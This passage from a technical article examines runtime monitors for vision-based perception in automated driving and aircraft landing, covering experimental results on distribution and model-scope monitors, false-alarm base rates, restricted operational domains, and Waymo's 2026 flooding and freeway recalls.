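3. Divide these lists into groups, and draw the smallest box around each group by recording the lowest and highest value of every number.
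4. In operation, accept a detection if its list lies inside one of the boxes, and reject it otherwise.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and in one group the first ranges from 2.1 to 4.0 and the second from −1.5 to 0.3. A new detection with the values 3.0 and 1.2 is outside this group's box. If it is also outside every other group's box, the monitor rejects it.

Step 2 comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). Misclassified images often produce unusual internal values, so even a few can enlarge a box. One of the paper's networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Across 54 test scenarios, leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

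The box method needs a detection to check. If the detector finds nothing in an image, there is no list to compare with the boxes, so the method is poorly suited to catching missed pedestrians.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), another landing study, defines model scope by the meaning of the model's internal features. An input is out of scope if the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its final stage has been shown to rely. The system should then discard the output, however high its confidence. An engineer would also learn from such an alarm which features were missing, whereas a position outside a box is hard to interpret.

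### Three monitors in series

Dario and colleagues put a domain monitor, a distribution monitor and a model-scope monitor in series around a runway detector. The first two run before the detector because they do not need its output. The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small network designed for speed. They trained it further on runway images that satisfied the approach-cone part of the ODD. The domain monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, since LARD has no weather records. In a real aircraft, these values could come from satellite positioning and inertial sensors.

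The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. A detection counts as correct if the area it shares with the true runway box is at least 70 per cent of the area the two boxes cover together. The usual requirement is 50 per cent. If the detector misses the runway or draws a false box, the whole image counts as wrong.

Each monitor gets three scores, where $n$ is the number of images:

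$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{right and rejected}}{n}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others and gives the share of rejected images on which the detector was wrong.

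| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Domain and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Domain and model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Distribution and model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
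| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

(The error rate of 20.2 per cent does not quite fit the reported recall of 78.1 per cent. With one runway in each image, that recall means the detector missed the runway in 21.9 per cent of them.)

Together, the three monitors reject about half of the errors. Their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors are complementary. However, the monitors also reject 39 per cent of the correct outputs. Rejecting the same number of images at random would give a safety gain of 8.2 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for the monitors. Among accepted images, the error rate falls only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent.

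The distribution monitor does little better than chance on these images, since the detector is wrong on 21 per cent of the images the monitor rejects and on 20 per cent of all images. The model-scope monitor is clearly better, with almost the same safety gain and less than half the availability cost.

The loss of availability makes the domain monitor look somewhat worse than it is, because about a fifth of the test images are outside the approach cone, where the system is not supposed to operate even if the detector finds the runway. Within the cone, the other two monitors together reject 33 per cent of the wrong outputs and 24 per cent of the correct ones. That is still a poor trade-off, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three categories, so more sophisticated ones may perform better.

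### Five corruptions at three severities

For the second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded all 2,212 images with excess brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise, each at three severities, producing 33,180 images. They left out the domain monitor because the recorded positions and attitudes stayed the same. The runway ODD excludes fog, however, so a domain monitor with a visibility sensor could have rejected the foggy images.

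The table shows some of the results as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Distribution: gain | Distribution: cost | Model-scope: gain | Model-scope: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Light defocus blur | 24.6% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Strong defocus blur | 61.6% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
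| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The distribution monitor catches every error under strong defocus blur and strong noise, but only because it rejects every image. Under light noise it rejects 99.8 per cent of images, although the detector is right on 68 per cent of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. Rejecting so many images would be reasonable after a camera fault, when nobody should rely on them anyway, but less reasonable for slightly grainy images at dusk.

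Medium frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubles the detector's error rate, yet the distribution monitor rejects 19 per cent of the images, the same share as without any corruption. Light defocus blur, which adds only about four percentage points to the error rate, makes the monitor reject 34 per cent. The monitor reacts to changes in the four properties it tracks, and the size of those changes does not reliably show how much they affect the detector.

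The model-scope monitor performs worst under strong noise, where it catches only 6 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to the monitor's dependence on the model, since a disturbance that affects the model also affects the monitor. Another reason may be that heavy noise prevents the detector from finding any runway, which leaves the monitor with nothing to check. The results fit this explanation, since only 36 per cent of the monitor's rejections under strong noise are errors, although the detector is wrong on 82 per cent of the images.

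### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate monitor can still raise mostly false alarms if the inputs it looks for are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is out-of-distribution, and that a monitor detects 95 per cent of these and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are out-of-distribution and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also rejects 999 of the 99,900 normal inputs. The share of its alarms that are right is therefore

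$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

Better detection would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct, which would stay at about 9 per cent even if the monitor caught all 100 unusual inputs. For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of just under 0.1 per cent. For a camera that takes ten images a second, a rate of 1 per cent means an average of six false alarms a minute.

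The shuttle could ignore an alarm unless it lasted for several images. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so an odd-looking shopfront that causes one false alarm will probably cause several.

Hodge and colleagues recommend stating a monitor's requirements as numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The calculation shows that a team also needs to estimate how common unusual inputs are.

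The assumed detection rate of 95 per cent is the hardest of these figures to justify. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) argues that developers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on normal data but cannot measure its detection rate in absolute terms, because no dataset represents everything outside the intended scope. A detection rate of 95 per cent on blurred images is a poor guide to how well the monitor detects unfamiliar vehicles. Some simple checks have a predictable effect. In the paper's example, half of the out-of-scope cases occur because someone uses a vehicle approved for Germany in another country. If a location check catches 99 per cent of these, the team can claim an overall detection rate of 49.5 per cent without counting more advanced methods.

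False-alarm rates can also increase on new data. *RESCUE* (2026) tests monitors for robot arms whose control models act on camera images. When an alarm sounds, the robot stops and starts its task again. One monitor, set for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, had rates of 7.25 and 7.04 per cent on new data for two control models. *RESCUE* calculates that stopping does more good than harm only if the rate is below 1.01 per cent for the first model and 0.45 per cent for the second. The monitor therefore did more harm than good with the first model, even though it caught 88 per cent of that model's failures. The harms are different for a road vehicle, since a collision is far worse than a spoiled task, but its operator would also have to weigh the benefit of stopping against the harm.

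Tests on driving data show that alarms are less reliable when the event they predict is rare. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) monitor planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. Their monitor uses the planner's internal representation and its predictions of other road users' paths to estimate whether the planned path will cause a collision. They tested it with four planners on nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary driving. When they set the monitor to catch half of all collisions, between 46.5 and 63.1 per cent of its alarms were correct. In a simulator that generates dangerous scenes, about half of the samples for one planner were collisions, and 95 per cent of the alarms were correct at the same setting.

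In that simulator, braking to a standstill on each alarm reduced the planner's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent, which shows that the alarms come early enough to be useful. However, needless braking does little harm in a test made up of dangerous scenes, so the experiment does not show how the monitor would perform in normal traffic.

### Is unfamiliarity a useful proxy for error?

The main dispute about these monitors is whether it helps to know that an input is unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong outputs, so researchers should measure how well it does that. They make three objections to using unfamiliarity instead.

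Nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. In one experiment that brightened test images in steps, the network's accuracy at the second step was about 13 percentage points lower but still above 80 per cent. People could reasonably disagree about whether those images were out-of-distribution, but not about which outputs were wrong.

They also object that a model may be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. To test how much this matters, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector using the known source of each image. They ran the test on 27 out-of-distribution datasets with two types of network. For images of objects the network had never learned to name, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images had been altered by changes in brightness, blur or deliberate attacks, and it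 also rejected many correct outputs.

Monitors rank differently when they are scored on detecting errors than when they are scored on detecting unfamiliar images. Of the six monitors compared, the box method caught the most errors, but it did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, also judges monitors by how well they detect errors, whether or not the input is familiar.

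These experiments used small images of single objects, and the results depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a model is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar inputs and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If half of the test inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 91 per cent of the errors. If 1 in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it catches 1 per cent. Relying on unfamiliarity to catch errors may therefore work even less well in ordinary driving than in the published experiments.

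A test on missed people supports this. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor on images in which a detector had missed someone. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. A large angle means the detector has probably missed a person. Unlike the box method, the monitor can raise an alarm when the detector finds nothing.

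They compared it with methods that learn only from images without misses and reject anything unusual. Each method's threshold allowed 5 per cent false alarms on familiar images. The table gives the share of people the detector found in the images each method accepted, for four of the seven image sets.

| Method | Everyday photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Handmade objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
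| No monitor | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 31.5% |
| Unfamiliarity, by distance to similar training images | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 38.5% |
| Unfamiliarity, by departure from common patterns | 65.5% | 67.3% | 34.1% | 34.5% |
| Monitor trained on misses | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 37.0% |

An image's unfamiliarity barely predicts misses on everyday photographs, while the monitor trained on misses helps a great deal. A method that measures unfamiliarity does best on sketches and handmade objects, which differ greatly from the training data.

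One weakness of the comparison, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, is that their monitor learned from examples of failures and most of the others did not. A method that also learned from failures, but used DINO's description alone, reached only 69.1 per cent on everyday photographs. The monitor may also benefit from rejecting crowds, because an image with twenty people is more likely to contain a miss than an image with one. They claim in their conclusion that the monitor achieves about 85 per cent on new kinds of images too, but their results average 34.2 per cent.

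There are still good reasons to keep distribution monitors. An unfamiliar input lies outside the conditions that the data cover, so no test results support the model's output, even if it is correct, and a safety assessor may prefer to reject it. Errors on unfamiliar inputs also tend to last. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one ordinary image may find her in the next, but if the camera is out of focus, the detector may miss people for the whole trip.

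Guérin and colleagues accept that most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can also detect errors, but they object to judging these methods by how well they detect unfamiliarity. Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Guérin's paper, use both kinds of monitor and score both against the detector's errors. This seems the best approach, provided a team also reports how many correct outputs each monitor rejects and tests on a realistic mix of inputs.

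### Linking errors to operating conditions

An alarm based on pixel statistics or internal features doesn't identify which condition caused the problem. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025) address this in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* with a monitor that learns from the detector's past errors and the conditions in which they occurred. It groups similar conditions and represents each group by a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street with an image contrast of 0.67. For each group, the team calculates the share of images on which perception was wrong. This share is close to $m(c)$, the miss rate in each condition, which an ordinary ODD leaves out.

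The calculation includes a margin for the limited number of images. If a group has $N$ images and an error rate of $\gamma$, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is

$$\Delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{N}}$$

With 20 errors in 400 images, the error rate is 5 per cent and the margin is about 2 percentage points, so the team should plan for 7 per cent. The formula assumes the images are independent, but 400 frames from one drive may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent images.

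Salvi and colleagues report that on naturalistic driving data, their monitor improved safety more than established monitors did while maintaining availability. It can learn from new data without starting from scratch, which helps when developers retrain the detector often. But it can only connect errors to conditions that someone has recorded. If the data don't record low sun, the monitor will group errors caused by low sun under another condition, such as "clear, daytime", and make that condition look worse than it is.

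Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from hazards instead of recorded errors. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian unless it is already stationary. The method has four steps:

1. List the hazards and trace each one back to its causes in a fault tree. A collision, for instance, may follow from a failure to detect a pedestrian, which may follow from fog or poor light.
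2. Turn the operating conditions at the ends of the tree into measurable ODD attributes with limits.
3. Convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Add factors for the completeness of the data, the adequacy of the tests and the model's own uncertainty.
4. In operation, enter the current conditions and calculate the probability that the detector is working safely.

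Monte Carlo dropout estimates the model's uncertainty by running the network several times on the same image with different random parts switched off. If the outputs differ widely, the model is uncertain. The Bayesian network allows this uncertainty to be interpreted differently in different conditions, which a fixed limit on uncertainty would not. For example, consistent outputs might mean that the detector is right 99 per cent of the time in dry weather but only 93 per cent in heavy rain (both figures are invented).

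The proposal combines the ODD, the evidence from training and the model's behaviour in one calculation, which none of the three monitors does alone. So far it is a proof of concept. Its software demonstrates the calculation but does not test how many errors the score would catch. Experts supply most of the probabilities at first, and operating data can refine them later.

Its measure of data completeness is also weak. It divides the number of times relevant scenarios appear by the total number of samples, so a dataset that showed the same relevant scenario in every image would get a perfect score.

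The method can also adjust the ODD's limits by learning rules from simulations, and one published example shows why an engineer should review these rules. At speeds above about 57 km/h in heavier rain, a learned rule places the car inside its ODD only when the fog value is at most 2,615. The paper's table of attributes defines fog by visibility in metres, so by that definition the rule permits driving only in the worse visibility. Either the rule reflects a quirk of the simulation, or the fog value measures something other than visibility.

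## Restricting operation when a check fails, and the Waymo recalls of 2026

A monitor improves safety only if its alarms change how the vehicle drives. The planner can slow the vehicle, leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, avoid a road or a manoeuvre, hand control to a human, or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The best choice depends on what has gone wrong and where the vehicle is.

Slowing down works best when perception's range has shrunk, since a slower vehicle needs less warning. For a detection range $d$, a delay $t$ and a deceleration $a$, the earlier stopping-distance formula gives a highest safe speed of

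$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right)$$

On the wet road of the earlier example, a range of 15 metres allows about 33 km/h and a range of 5 metres about 17 km/h. The planner can use the formula only if the monitor estimates the range instead of just reporting "inside" or "outside". Slowing down also does little to protect a pedestrian in a dark coat whom perception misses at every distance.

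A vehicle can keep moving after some partial failures by avoiding certain manoeuvres. For example, a car that loses its rear-facing radar can stay in its lane until the next exit. Handing over control takes longer, and a driver using a Level 3 feature may need several seconds to understand the situation. A driverless shuttle can hand over only to staff in a control centre, who see the road through the shuttle's own cameras.

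Stopping is the last resort, and how safe it is depends on where the vehicle stops. A shuttle doing 25 km/h can usually pull over on a shopping street, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle to the traffic behind it.

### Narrowing the permitted domain after a fault

*An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan et al., 2018) proposed a way to choose among these responses. The vehicle keeps a copy of its ODD in software and shrinks it when part of the system fails. The reduced domain is called the restricted operational domain (ROD).

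Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe the design as two layers, one that drives and one that supervises. The supervision layer has four parts. With an invented fault in the shuttle's lidar, they would work as follows:

1. A system health monitor detects that the lidar has stopped working.
2. The ROD manager works out which conditions the shuttle can no longer handle, in this case night, and removes them from the permitted domain.
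3. The ROD monitor checks whether the shuttle is still operating within the limits that remain.
4. The system supervisor selects a mode, such as normal driving or an emergency manoeuvre.

With the lidar fault, the shuttle is still inside its restricted domain at noon and can carry on, but at nine in the evening it is outside and the supervisor has to stop it. A simpler system that stopped for every lidar fault would be just as safe at night but would strand passengers unnecessarily at noon. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Colwell aims to keep as much function as possible after a failure. He also implemented the design as a proof of concept.

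Step 2 is the hard part because someone has to know which conditions perception can still handle without the lidar. The team needs a new $F$ (the conditions in which perception is good enough for the planner) for every state of the system, and ten components that can each work or fail have 1,024 such states. Giving each fault its own list of conditions to remove and applying all the relevant lists would be simpler, but it fails when two components back each other up. If the shuttle can drive in daylight without its lidar or without its radar, but not without both, neither list removes daylight, so the shuttle would keep driving in daylight after losing both.

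A health monitor also checks for faults, but many weaknesses in perception aren't faults. Low sun and a wet road can weaken perception even when every sensor is working as designed. The manager could respond to low sun only if another monitor reported it and an engineer had already written a rule for it.

### Giving the planner the monitor's results

Nolte and colleagues object to treating monitoring as a separate layer. They discuss a design by Törngren and others with one channel for normal driving and another that supervises it. This design apparently allows only a switch between normal and degraded operation, because the supervisor cannot influence decisions in the normal channel. Colwell and colleagues considered passing monitoring results to the driving algorithms but left it to future work.

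Nolte and colleagues favour an alternative in which the vehicle maintains a model of its own capabilities. Some of their earlier work arranges these in a graph, where each capability has a quality score and depends on others. For instance, keeping a safe distance would depend on detecting the vehicle ahead, which would depend on the radar and cameras. If rain lowers the score for detection, the scores of the capabilities that depend on it also fall, and the planner can slow the vehicle or change lanes before anything has failed outright.

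This uses more of the monitors' information but makes the system harder to verify. A supervisor with three modes needs three sets of tests, whereas a planner that adjusts to a dozen scores behaves slightly differently for every combination of them. Errors in the scores also cause errors in the driving.

Nolte and colleagues want both. They point out that decisions such as changing lanes can take seconds, while the vehicle has to compensate for critical errors much faster, which may require a redundant fallback layer. A car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in two seconds.

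### When no safe manoeuvre is left

Both designs assume that the vehicle has time to react. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, shows how a change in the weather can remove that time. In its example, a car follows another on a motorway and computes its safe gap from a physical model. The model's settings, such as maximum braking and response time, depend on the conditions.

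Suppose both cars travel at speed $v$, the follower reacts after $t$ seconds and brakes at $a_r$, and the leader brakes at $a_f$. The follower needs a gap of

$$g = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v^2}{2a_f}$$

Take a speed of 100 km/h and a delay of 0.5 seconds. On a dry road, let the follower brake at 6 m/s² and the leader, which has better tyres, at 8. The gap must then be 30 metres. Rain reduces the two figures to 4 and 6, and the gap must be 46 metres. (The numbers are invented.)

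A car that was correctly following at exactly 30 metres when the rain began is now 16 metres too close. If the leader brakes as hard as it can at that moment, the follower would have to brake at 4.8 m/s² to avoid a collision, but the wet road allows only 4 m/s², so the planner cannot prevent the crash. About two seconds of gentle braking would have restored a safe gap, because the follower needs less room as it slows down.

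When conditions change, Fraunhofer therefore checks whether the car can still brake hard enough to avoid a rear-end collision and how long it will take to become safe again. Depending on thresholds for both, the car carries on or performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. In the example, the first check fails at once, but a minimum risk manoeuvre cannot make up the missing 16 metres.

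The remedy has to come before the weather changes. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 50 metres here and would be enough in both kinds of weather. A planner could likewise always keep the gap that the worst permitted conditions would require, though this would mean longer gaps on dry days. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* goes further and treats ensuring that the system will not leave its ODD as part of the safety case. For weather that changes within seconds, that means either forecasting the change or making the ODD wide enough to include it.

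### The flooding recall

Two recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show the effects of these choices in a large fleet. Waymo owns every affected car, so it could make the changes itself without notifying owners or dealers.

Waymo filed the first recall on 30 April 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). It covers 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The official notice is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that Waymo completed for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo says in the form that the defect occurs on higher-speed roads, where the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

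The recall stemmed from an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. The water swept it into Salado Creek in San Antonio, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports.

Waymo changed the whole fleet's "approved scope of operation", which is in effect its ODD, the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further conditions in which a car is more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. The notice describes this as an interim remedy and the final one as still in development. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank.

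The notice does not explain why the defect affects only faster roads. One possibility is that stopping there is dangerous, so the planner slowed the car instead. Stopping can also cause problems on slower streets. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin held up traffic, apparently because of water on the road, while witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

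### The freeway recall

The second recall, in June 2026, covers 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July, lists two groups of incidents.

In Phoenix, Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again while it looked for the root causes, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall.

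Waymo attributes the defect to the cars giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It again left the separate field for the cause blank.

This recall did get a final remedy. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The software recognises construction zones better and gives them a higher priority relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, so the planner can now act before the detection is firm. Waymo also improved its identification of planned zones and made its remote staff better able to help a car that enters one.

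### Which links failed

The first four rows of the table list the links between the test evidence and the planner's assumption that perception works throughout the ODD, and the last row gives the planner's response.

| | Flooding | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions inside the ODD | Probably, since Waymo excluded more conditions only afterwards | Not stated |
| Data cover the ODD | Unknown | Unknown |
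| Performance carries over | The car did detect the water | Doubtful for the cars that did not recognise signs or zones |
| Right quantity measured | Doubtful if perception reported water but not its depth | No indication either way |
| Planner's response | Slowed instead of stopping | May have put other hazards first |

The flooding notice points mainly to the last row. Perception reported a hazard, but the car still drove into it. Better detection of water in the training or test data would not have helped if the planner had the wrong rule for responding.

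Measuring the wrong quantity may have contributed, though. A planner needs the water's depth to choose between stopping and driving on. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech, in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), says that cars typically struggle to estimate a puddle's depth precisely. If perception could report only "possibly too deep", the planner lacked the information to make that choice, and slowing down may have been a compromise between stopping for shallow water and driving into deep water.

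The freeway recall is more mixed. The six Phoenix incidents are failures of recognition. For the seven in the Bay Area, the "and/or" wording doesn't specify how many cars failed to recognise the zone and how many recognised it but prioritised something else, in which case perception met the coverage contract.

It is also unclear whether the ODD included construction zones. If Waymo excluded them, the cars left their ODD without detecting that they had, because a car that fails to detect the closure sign also misses the evidence that it is leaving. If Waymo included them, perception was not good enough in a condition that the ODD permitted.

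Neither case proves a gap in the training data, which Waymo has not published. A car could miss a closure sign because the data contained very few of them, because the data contained thousands but the signs in Phoenix looked different, or because the model made one of the errors that an average error rate allows. The dates suggest that the errors were not independent, since five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day and all seven Bay Area incidents on another. The cars have the same driving system, so if one fails to recognise a closure, the next may well miss it too.

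Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides over half a million trips a week, so 13 incidents in about five weeks is a low average per trip. But a road worker would want to know how many of the Waymo cars that reach a closed lane drive into it, and the notices don't include that rate.

### Narrowing the ODD as a remedy

Waymo's first step in both recalls was to shrink the ODD. In the earlier notation, the planner needs $O$, the ODD, to lie inside $F$. Removing conditions from $O$ takes only a decision, so it is faster than enlarging $F$ by improving perception, which takes new software and new tests. Waymo narrowed the ODD on the day of the San Antonio incident, whereas six weeks passed between the Bay Area incidents and the end of the software update.

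Restricting operation works only if the vehicle or its operator can detect or anticipate the excluded conditions. This is easy for freeways because the car can locate itself on a map. A car that Waymo has barred from freeways will not enter a freeway construction zone, even if it detects cones poorly. The drawback is that Waymo loses every freeway trip to avoid a problem on a few of them.

Flooding is harder because the operator depends on forecasts. On 20 May, a month after the interim remedy, a sudden downpour in Atlanta left an empty Waymo car stuck in standing water. FOX 5 Atlanta reported in *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* that this happened before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's internal triggers could take effect. Debris in the storm drains contributed, and a map of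 low-lying roads would not show which drains were blocked.

A passenger's trip in the same storm shows how a car can behave when the exclusion fails. Rachael Knudsen described it in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Her car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a member of staff had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water and got stuck again. The 20-minute trip took two and a half hours.

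This is one person's account, but its difference from the April incident matters because a car that enters water at normal speed may not have recognised the water at all, which would be a failure of perception. The attempt to pull over also shows that a safe stop depends on perception, since the car has to recognise a safe place to stop.

The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as flooding from a burst water main, and got no answer. Weather limits cannot exclude that case, so the car itself has to detect the water and respond correctly.

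Cautious limits also have drawbacks. Suppose flash floods hit a city on ten days a year, and forecasts predict eight of them but also predict floods on 20 days when none occur. An operator that pauses whenever a flood is forecast loses 28 days of service and still has cars on the road for two floods. In May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four cities in Texas because of floods and forecasts of more rain.

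Two pauses in San Francisco show how much a timely pause depends on the forecast. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams before Waymo suspended the service. Days later, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November, ahead of a forecast storm and the highest tides of the year. Tides are among the most predictable hazards, and the city had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

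Widening the ODD again carries a separate risk, because the operator then relies on evidence that the underlying weakness is gone. Waymo let its cars back onto freeways in late June, relying on the new software. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic the next day. The June remedy evidently did not cover these cases, though no public document establishes that it failed for the same reason as before.

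California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed two further recalls on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents and was still working on the remedy. The other recall followed a collision that occurred when a car was following a police officer's directions and something temporarily obstructed the officer.

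This time the regulator decides when the ODD can expand. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will review Waymo's corrections once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo therefore has to show that both its perception and its planner work in these conditions before its driverless cars can return to the state's freeways.
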